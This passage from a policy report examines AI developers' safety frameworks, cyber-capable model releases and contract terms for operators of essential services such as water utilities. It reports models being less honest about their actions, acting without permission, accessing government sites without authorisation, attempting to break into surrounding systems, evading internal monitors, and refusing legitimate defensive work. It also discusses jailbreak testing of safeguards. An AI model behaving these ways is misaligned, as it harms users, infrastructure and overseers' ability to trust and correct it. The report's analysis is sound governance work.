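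| Microsoft | A rating from low to critical for offensive cyber operations | Hold the release if safeguards are inadequate | Halt if safeguards are inadequate |

METR found that nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI promised only to halt releases, so their promises, like Halden's, do not cover training or internal use.

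### Accidents and lost services

The policies mostly address attacks. METR lists help with biological weapons, automated research, and cyberattacks as the most common dangers they cover, and its example of a cyberattack is one on "critical societal infrastructure". But a model can also disrupt an essential service without being used in an attack.

Some policies cover an agent that acts beyond its instructions, if the consequences are bad enough. OpenAI plans for harm caused by a malicious user and harm caused by a "misaligned" model acting by itself. Its safeguards against the second include restricting what the model can access and having people or other models monitor it. But its framework requires these safeguards only for a model that has crossed a threshold, and the harm it covers is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An ordinary coding agent that deleted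 a hospital's records would meet neither condition.

Anthropic's third threshold comes a little closer to covering critical infrastructure. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage "either deliberately or inadvertently". The company expects this to matter first inside AI companies and perhaps later in "government and other high-stakes settings", which could include a grid control room. But the sabotage must make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, so a model that mistakenly cut power to a city for two days would fall well short of the threshold.

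The twelve policies cover almost no ordinary errors or losses of service. METR's list of the dangers they address doesn't include outages or the withdrawal of a model that an operator depends on. Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers insecure computer code in its policy, which is the closest item to an ordinary mistake. If the model that sorts an ambulance service's emergency calls stops working overnight, its developer has probably not broken its safety policy.

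This narrow scope can be defended, because a policy that treated every outage as a reason to halt development would soon lose its force. OpenAI and Anthropic also point out that they have other rules for smaller harms. But operators cannot infer from a strict safety policy that a model is reliable.

### Where the companies keep their discretion

All these policies leave room for judgement, including about whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's advisory group makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, so a test score alone does not settle the question. This is sensible when a test is flawed, but it also lets a company explain away a result it dislikes.

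Honest readings of a threshold can differ, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. A model, or the company's overall progress, meets this threshold if AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it stated that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

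In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed Anthropic's models as they stood in July, with access to much unpublished data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. If careful people with the same data can disagree about an R&D threshold, they can also disagree about how many systems count as "many" in OpenAI's cyber threshold.

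OpenAI may also lower its safeguards after confirming that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. The reasoning rests on "marginal risk", the risk that one company's model adds to what other models already pose. If criminals can already use a competitor's model to attack a water plant, releasing another one may add little risk. OpenAI must judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor, though this last condition requires little if the competitor has no safeguards.

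OpenAI's advisory group may also consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's behaviour could therefore affect a release without OpenAI invoking the exception, and the framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge that publicly.

Management has the final say at both companies. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendation. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management. The board and the trust must approve a decision only if marginal risk plays a major part in it.

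The companies can change these policies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

Many of the changes are harmless, and some add duties. For example, version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports (Anthropic, 2026). But an older entry in the log of revisions shows how a company can adjust a rule to its own conduct. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic wanted to avoid rushed, low-quality testing, which is a fair reason, and the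 delay was minor, but nobody outside the company had a say in the change.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

The most disputed amendment is version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The version it replaced, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic would therefore have to wait if its safeguards were not ready. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces this promise to pause to the first version in 2023.

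The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding. They include making a strong argument that a model with dangerous capabilities is safe, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In place of the old promise, it commits to publishing a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. An outside body must review the report if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers cannot judge the risk.

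Anthropic's policy still requires it to hold back a highly capable model, meaning one past the threshold for automated research, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it must wait until its own are as good. The policy does not require delay in what is probably the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor lacks strong safety measures or Anthropic cannot tell whether they all have them.

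Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on all developers. It says that if it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but wanted to prepare for it. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Anthropic also argues that lists of required safeguards written years in advance had proved too rigid.

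The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. A follow-up post by thezvi adds that many people had relied on those commitments in important decisions, and describes the new policy as built on flexibility. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, thinks that specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better.

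Anthropic's new argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. The chance that criminals attack a water company with AI depends largely on the most permissive capable model they can get, so one careful developer's pause may do little to protect the company. But if a model breaks out of its own developer's test environment and into a hospital network, that developer could have prevented it by waiting, whatever its competitors were doing. The old promise covered both kinds of danger, but the argument justifies relaxing it mainly for the first.

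Anthropic could have made its 2023 promise conditional on what its competitors did, but it did not. Even if the argument for the change is right, readers now have to ask which of the current commitments will survive the next change in circumstances. Still, it is better for a company that expects to break a promise under pressure to withdraw it openly beforehand, and the regular reports give outsiders more to examine than they had before.

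Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy made explicit that the company can hold back a model even when the policy does not require it to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this is a statement of intent, because the company alone would decide when its beliefs had changed.

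### One model under two policies

Suppose a developer tests a new model on ten hardened systems of the kind that banks, hospitals and utilities use. Without human help, the model finds previously unknown flaws in eight of them and breaks in. It fails on the other two, both industrial controllers from water plants. Before the tests, the developer decided that nine successes would suggest a Critical level of ability.

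If the developer is OpenAI, the model's score is below the Critical threshold. The Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is not Critical and recommend nothing further on that question. The model clearly meets the High threshold, so OpenAI can continue training it and can release it once it has adequate safeguards against misuse.

But the group could also reach the opposite conclusion from the same score. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. The testers may have had poor software for talking to water-plant controllers, and a better-equipped attacker might have succeeded. The group might order a deep dive, or decide that eight systems out of ten count as "many". If it concluded that the model was Critical, OpenAI would have to halt development unless it had specified adequate safeguards and put them in place. OpenAI's early announcement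 about Astra suggests that it would be cautious, though the framework does not require it to be.

If the developer is Anthropic, neither eight out of ten nor ten out of ten would cross a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, so releasing the model to everyone the next day would not breach any limit the policy sets for cyberattacks. The company would assess the model's hacking ability under its legal compliance framework. It might also consider whether a model this skilled could sabotage Anthropic's own work, a risk covered by the policy's third threshold. The chief executive and the scaling officer could still hold the model back, and Anthropic has previously restricted a model because of its hacking ability.

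If a competitor had already released an equally capable model with hardly any safeguards, OpenAI's leadership could publicly admit that it was lowering the company's own requirements and then do so without the board's prior approval. At Anthropic, the board and the trust would both have to approve the risk report if the competitor's release was a major part of the argument for going ahead. Anthropic's policy limits the model itself less strictly than OpenAI's does, but in this case it requires more oversight of the decision.

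## What have developers done when a model could endanger essential systems?

A written policy is only a rough guide to what a company will do with a dangerous model. Anthropic's main safety policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, yet the company's best-known decision to hold back a model was due to concerns about hacking. OpenAI's framework has such a threshold, and OpenAI released the first model to reach the framework's top level two days after confirming the rating. A few weeks later, it abandoned a different model that had become too willing to act without permission.

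### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous output.

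Anthropic set up a restricted release called Project Glasswing. Eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to look for flaws in their own systems, as would more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. JPMorganChase was the only launch partner from outside the technology industry. Starting with software makers was sensible because fixing a flaw at the source protects everyone who installs the fix. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use, $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and a public report within 90 days.

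Outsiders could check some of this. Anthropic described a few flaws after their maintainers had fixed them. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document without revealing its contents. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the document, and anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text has not changed since April. This proves only what Anthropic knew, not how much damage an attacker could have done with it.

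An update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that the model rated as serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated cyberattacks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses as tests. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

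The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This supports the restriction more strongly than it supports the programme, because attackers would have gained most from the improved ability to exploit flaws. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, and Anthropic acknowledged in May that publicly available models could already find large numbers of them.

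### A public version after two months

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly. On 2 June, it repeated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had yet to develop them. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone and described the safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release". Anthropic's head of product management told Fortune that the company felt more confident in its guardrails.

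A week is a short time for such a change. Anthropic and outside groups had spent the weeks before the launch trying to break the safeguards, so the final tests may have finished that week. But Anthropic never gave a standard that the safeguards had to meet in its April, May and June posts, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had met its standard or lowered it.

Fable 5 relies mainly on classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. If a request seems to involve hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless work. The company also began keeping all traffic on such models for 30 days to investigate attempted misuse. Vetted defenders and infrastructure providers received Claude Mythos 5, which is the same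 model as Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards.

Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that broadly defeats a model's safeguards, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK institute made progress towards one in a brief testing period. Anthropic published that result too, and wrote that preventing such methods completely is probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and difficult enough that it could catch attackers before they did much harm.

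On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had to cut off every customer, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the order seemed to rest on one narrow jailbreak, which had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It said it had received only verbal evidence, so outsiders have little evidence for judging the dispute. The government relaxed the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered officials more early access.

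On 26 June, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model first to a small group of vetted partners, Reuters reported in *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6*. The wider launch was due on 9 July, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). Neither company had promised in its safety policy to wait for officials.

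### OpenAI's vetted access and its halted release

OpenAI had already begun to separate defenders from other users. In late April, it announced that it would give GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, to "critical cyber defenders" within days (Çelebi, 2026, *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber*). It later set two levels of access for a single model, GPT-6 Astra. Most customers would get Astra with strong restrictions on hacking, while a few vetted ones would get its full abilities.

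OpenAI first warned that Astra might be "Critical" for cybersecurity on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios at the time that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it would delay the release. OpenAI confirmed the rating in September, based partly on tests by experts of Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI reported that the model found previously unknown flaws in both and worked out how to exploit them.

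OpenAI responded with new rules, which it described in August. An alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes straight to its safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place.

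Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's tests. It refused 91.5% of disguised requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs without production safeguards, while Astra never tried. But OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) of 3 September that Astra was better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to. These abilities made misbehaviour by the released model harder to detect.

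A spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) said that those with full access to Astra's hacking abilities included the US government and others "responsible for protecting critical digital infrastructure and, broadly, critical infrastructure". OpenAI declined to name them. It may have had good security reasons, since naming testers could make them targets, but outsiders can't tell whether any water company or hospital was among them.

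OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, having planned to launch it in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the new model was better at finishing difficult tasks without help. However, it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation.

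For an organisation that runs agents on live equipment, these faults may matter more than skill at hacking. A grid operator can limit what an agent can access, but it also needs an accurate account of what the agent did. OpenAI's capability thresholds do not measure either fault. The company had already released a model that it rated Critical for its capabilities when it held back GPT-6.1 because of its behaviour.

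Outsiders could confirm the cancellation, because the model was never released, but they could not examine the test results behind it. The cancellation also came a day before the White House accord, when showing restraint was useful. But publicity does not seem enough to explain it, since OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product and could have made a smaller gesture. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC the next day that the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model", as Rugaber and colleagues reported.

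The pause in releases was short, and OpenAI in effect skipped a version. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the next version, on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and what cannot be recalled

Anthropic and OpenAI run their models on computers they control or rent, so they can watch for misuse and close accounts. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, intended to publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone who downloaded them could run a private copy that Moonshot could not monitor or withdraw, and a skilled user could train that copy to stop refusing dangerous requests. Most of the safeguards on Fable 5 and Astra would therefore have been useless for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

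Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse, a precaution that would remain in effect wherever the model's weights were copied. "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement between the two models.

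Moonshot released the model on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) reports that by 3 December the model led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Outsiders can run the model to check the 81%, but the 90.5% is Moonshot's own unverified figure.

The small effect is unsurprising because a model can learn a good deal about breaking software from learning how to write and repair it, and a developer cannot remove that knowledge without ruining the model for ordinary programming. A determined user could also train the missing material back in. Still, an attacker starting from a less capable model has to spend some extra time and money, and a developer that has decided to publish weights has few other options. A commitment to test the filtered model and keep the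 weights private if it is still too capable would make more difference. Moonshot published its model's weights despite having the 81% score, which was far above the previous model's.

Open weights also help defenders. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to the attack by OpenAI's models, but they refused, apparently because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead. A hospital under attack could face the same problem, with less time to find an alternative.

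### Publishing results about cryptography

Banks, utilities and hospitals rely on cryptography to keep messages secret and to confirm that a command or software update comes from the right sender. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers about lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist future quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results, so a promise that covered only public releases would not have applied to this work, even though much of the world's infrastructure will soon depend on lattice cryptography.

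The Record reported in "AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say" (December 2026) that one paper describes a new attack, while the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The attack would need a quantum computer and applies to certain lattice problems with extra structure. The work it requires grows much more slowly with problem size than cryptographers would like. Anthropic provided computer-checkable proofs, so outsiders could verify the mathematics without trusting the model or the company.

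The Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), a panel of cryptographers, assessed what the attack meant for systems in use in "Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography". It concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two main US standards for lattice cryptography. It expects the attack to improve, but advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. The papers came out on 30 November and the assessment is dated the same month, so the panel had presumably seen the work in advance. On 3 December, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said in "NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security" that it remained confident in its standards.

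In the same week, US officials urged organisations to move faster because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries are separate from Anthropic's results, according to The Record's "UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat..." (December 2026). The US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

Specialists who examined the published findings about the replacement cryptography still recommend that operators move to it. The unpublished findings are about the cryptography operators are leaving, and they give operators a reason to hurry. Together, the findings do not show that the replacement is as unsafe as the old system. Anyone with the training can check the published findings, but operators have to take the unpublished ones on trust.

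Keeping the second set secret may well be right. Publishing the details of a weakness before people can replace the affected system would help attackers, just as publishing an unrepaired software flaw would. Anthropic's attack had no such immediate use, so publishing it carried little risk and brought in expert criticism early. A general promise to publish research, or to withhold it, would be wrong for one of these cases. A better promise would specify who assesses a finding before publication and who warns the affected operators.

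### How long a restriction lasts

A company's restrictions cover only its own model, so they lose much of their value once a competitor offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. In June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and claimed that it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in April. If so, other developers could be expected to reach its level by around November even without special effort.

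Publishing the weights of a comparable model permanently ends the protection that restricted access provides. A second restricted model does not, because criminals still have to get past one company's vetting or the other's safeguards. It is unclear, based on one test score, whether Kimi K3.1 Pro can match what Mythos could do in April. But Moonshot published Kimi's weights just under seven months after the Mythos announcement, and a later open model will presumably be better.

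A delay of several months still makes restrictions worthwhile if people use it to repair the systems that attackers would otherwise reach first.

### Has the head start protected infrastructure?

The figures from Anthropic's May update show where the work slows down. They cover flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and many commercial products contain. "Serious" flaws are those of high or critical severity.

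| Stage by 22 May 2026 | Number of serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview flagged them | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic checked them | 1,752 |
| The checks confirmed them as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported them to maintainers | About 530, including some that nobody had checked |
| Maintainers repaired them | 75 |

Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic pointed out that the programme was young and that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, which were both fair points in May.

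The first is less convincing now. In November, the security firm VulnCheck published a critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, a repair rate of about 4% ("Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes", Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). The list may not cover the same flaws as the May figures, so the two rates can't be compared directly. Unannounced repairs would raise the true rate, but even if maintainers had fixed five times as many flaws as the list shows, roughly four in five would still be open.

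An unpatched flaw becomes more dangerous as other models improve. While only Mythos could find it, leaving it for a few months was fairly safe. Once an attacker's model can find it too, the maintainer has to fix it before the attacker exploits it, and Anthropic's report has helped only if someone acted on it.

Organisations that own their code and employ people to fix it have done much better. Customers of a separate Anthropic product repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a publicly available model. This again suggests that access to the most powerful model matters less than having staff who can act on the results. More repairs also create more work for the organisations that use the software. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security equipment, put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release, and every customer then had to test and install them. The bank outages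 in November, which a Senate spokesperson linked to botched patches, suggest that even rich operators struggle with this work.

Small operators have had much less direct help. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications. It looked for partners whose failure would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A rural water company or county hospital serves far fewer. Many of the new partners are vendors, so a small utility might benefit if its supplier is a partner and repairs a product, and the utility installs the update.

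When Glasswing had about 200 partners, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In October, it expanded a programme through which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. This is an improvement for a regional power company with a security team, but a water company with one technician has nobody to apply or to read the results.

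New flaws may not be a small operator's main problem. The attackers in the August advisory on industrial controllers used weaknesses that were already public, so early access to Mythos would not have stopped them. Anthropic's $100 million in credits pays for using its model, and its $4 million in donations went to open-source groups. In June, the company promised to shift its support towards fixing flaws and getting the repairs installed, the step where small operators most need help.

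## What do developers owe operators that run essential services on their models?

An operator that patches its software to defend against one AI model may use another to run its plant, so it may be a developer's customer as well as a possible victim. As a customer, it has a contract and can in principle enforce what the developer has agreed to.

Fenwick Water, a fictional utility serving 60,000 people, wants an assistant that reads its sensors and recommends pump speeds and chlorine doses. It buys one from a software vendor, which built it on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and may access the model through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. Fenwick's only contract is with the vendor, which has its own contract with the developer or the cloud provider. The people who drink the water have no contract with any of the technology companies.

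A developer's duties therefore extend to Fenwick only if the vendor's contract passes them on. The developer's restrictions extend to downstream users more easily. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, applies to customers who access its models through a cloud provider and to the end users of products built on those models.

### What the usage policies allow

Anthropic forbids using its models to destroy or disrupt critical infrastructure, including water treatment plants and power grids. This rule is aimed at attackers and doesn't stop a utility from using a model in its own plant. The policy also states that it does not rule out any industry. But the part about physical equipment includes a confusing reminder that the general rules prohibit "actions related to weapons, critical infrastructure, violence, and surveillance". Taken alone, that would ban Fenwick's assistant. The general rules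 on infrastructure cover only disruption and unauthorised access, so the assistant is probably allowed, but Fenwick's lawyer might want Anthropic to confirm this in writing.

The other requirements depend on whether a person approves each action. Anthropic's rules for equipment do not apply if a qualified employee reads the recommended chlorine dose and enters it by hand, but they do if the assistant sets the dose itself, because releasing hazardous chemicals is a "high-risk physical action". A qualified person must then be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or stay in a safe state when that person steps in or the connection to Anthropic fails. Something other than the model, such as the dosing pump's own controller, must keep the dose within safe limits.

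The independent limit is probably the most valuable of these, because it works even if the model is wrong or an attacker has manipulated it. But Anthropic wrote the requirements to protect individuals from harm, and they do less to keep a service running. If a dosing pump stops safely, Fenwick still has no treated water until someone takes over.

Anthropic would also struggle to check compliance. It monitors how customers use its models, but it can't tell from this whether a chlorine tank has a working limit switch. It can warn customers, slow their access or cut them off, but cutting off a waterworks could make it less safe.

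These requirements used to be narrower. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* applied its high-risk rules only when a model's output reached consumers, not to dealings between businesses, so a vendor selling control software to a utility would probably have been exempt. The current rules apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to control dangerous equipment.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect that October, bar customers from automating high-stakes decisions in critical infrastructure without human review. Under this rule, someone at Fenwick would have to review the assistant's dosing decisions, whereas Anthropic would accept someone who could stop the equipment. OpenAI's rule is stricter as written, but if the assistant adjusts the dose every few minutes, the reviewer may soon approve everything, and a separate limit on the pump would protect people better.

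OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add that customers decide how much access and authority to give its agents. Customers are responsible for what the agents do and must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Fenwick and its vendor therefore have to decide what oversight is appropriate for chlorine.

Meta's 2024 terms for Llama 3 forbade using the model to operate critical infrastructure. Because Meta had published the model's weights, it could not cut off access for a utility that ignored the ban. The clause may have done more to protect Meta in a dispute than to protect people who rely on essential services.

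### Who pays for a wrong answer?

Suppose the assistant misreads a failing sensor and recommends too little chlorine. An employee accepts the recommendation, and Fenwick has to tell 60,000 people to boil their water.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard *Services Agreement* for business customers leaves most of this risk with the customer, here the vendor. The customer is "solely responsible" for judging whether an output is accurate and suitable for its purpose. OpenAI promises that the service will broadly match its documentation, but otherwise provides it "as is" and does not guarantee that outputs will be accurate or that defects will be repaired. The warranty includes no uptime figure. In its *Business terms*, apparently an older text, OpenAI explicitly declined to promise uninterrupted or error-free service.

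The agreement also limits what a customer can recover to the amount it paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months. If the vendor paid $400,000 that year for all its clients, and the incident cost Fenwick $3 million in bottled water, testing and repairs, the vendor could recover at most about 13% of the loss. It might get nothing, because it would first have to show that OpenAI had broken the contract, and the agreement excludes most indirect losses. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary of a more recent text, lists the same cap and a requirement to settle disputes by arbitration instead of in court.

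Customers also take on some of OpenAI's liability, because they agree to protect the company against outside claims about their applications. If a resident fell ill and sued OpenAI over the vendor's product, the vendor would have to cover OpenAI's costs. The vendor may have written a similar clause into its contract with Fenwick.

Such terms are common in the software business, and there are reasonable arguments for them. OpenAI cannot inspect every plant where someone uses its models, and Fenwick's engineers are better placed to notice a strange chlorine reading. A developer that had to cover every customer's worst-case losses would also charge much more, or refuse to sell to utilities. These arguments are weaker when the fault is in the model and neither the vendor nor Fenwick could have found it by testing.

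OpenAI's public conduct suggests a broader view of its responsibilities than its contract does. When it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it treated an overstepping agent as its own problem. But its terms make the customer responsible if a released model oversteps in Fenwick's plant. Anthropic likewise makes users responsible for ensuring that their agents comply with its policy. Both companies promised controls over how deployed models behave when they signed the September accord, but the accord gives customers no right to see whether the controls work.

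OpenAI's agreement offers customers one useful piece of evidence, the latest independent audit of the company's security controls, which they can request once a year. The report is confidential, and the vendor may share it only with affiliates, employees, contractors and agents who need it. Fenwick is the vendor's client, so it would probably need OpenAI's permission to read the report. Even then, Fenwick would learn about OpenAI's security and very little about the model's advice on chlorine.

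### When a model changes or disappears

Fenwick might spend months testing its assistant and then find that the underlying model has changed. If an update "materially reduces" what the service can do, OpenAI must email the customer, who has five business days to decide whether to end the contract with 30 days' notice. The agreement does not require the email to arrive before the update. The email would go to the vendor, which would have only those five business days to test the new version, tell Fenwick and agree on what to do.

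An update can also improve a model overall but make it worse at one job. If the new version wrote better code but misread Fenwick's pressure logs, OpenAI could reasonably think it had not reduced the service. Halden AI's fictional contract, which gave a utility an outside test result 30 days before any move to a new model, would have been more useful here.

Developers sometimes promise more notice elsewhere. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its technical documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That August, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users almost no warning when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from the app. It restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, after complaints. Businesses that connected to the older models through OpenAI's programming interface kept their access, so whether an operator lost its model would have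 depended largely on which product its vendor used.

A notice period helps little when a government orders the withdrawal. The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, and the company announced the shutdown the same day. Customers went without the models for almost three weeks, until access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

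Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few essential services can have depended on it. A similar order against a model that utilities had used for a year would do much more damage. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that, until Congress acts, American developers' main products "can be suspended with little warning". OpenAI's agreement lets the company suspend a customer's access when the law requires it, and do so without warning where reasonably necessary, so Fenwick's vendor would have no claim for breach of contract.

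Anthropic's other models kept working in June, so a vendor that had also tested its assistant on one of them could have switched that evening. Other vendors would have had to choose between an untested model and no assistant.

A second model would not help with every kind of outage. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that routes traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users for several hours, although the models themselves had not failed. A customer that bought from both developers could have lost access to both because of a company with which it had no contract.

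In January 2024, Pendleton and colleagues warned of a related risk from concentrating so many services in a few huge cloud companies. They write that several large outages since then have supported their warning.

### Voluntary guidance on who should do what

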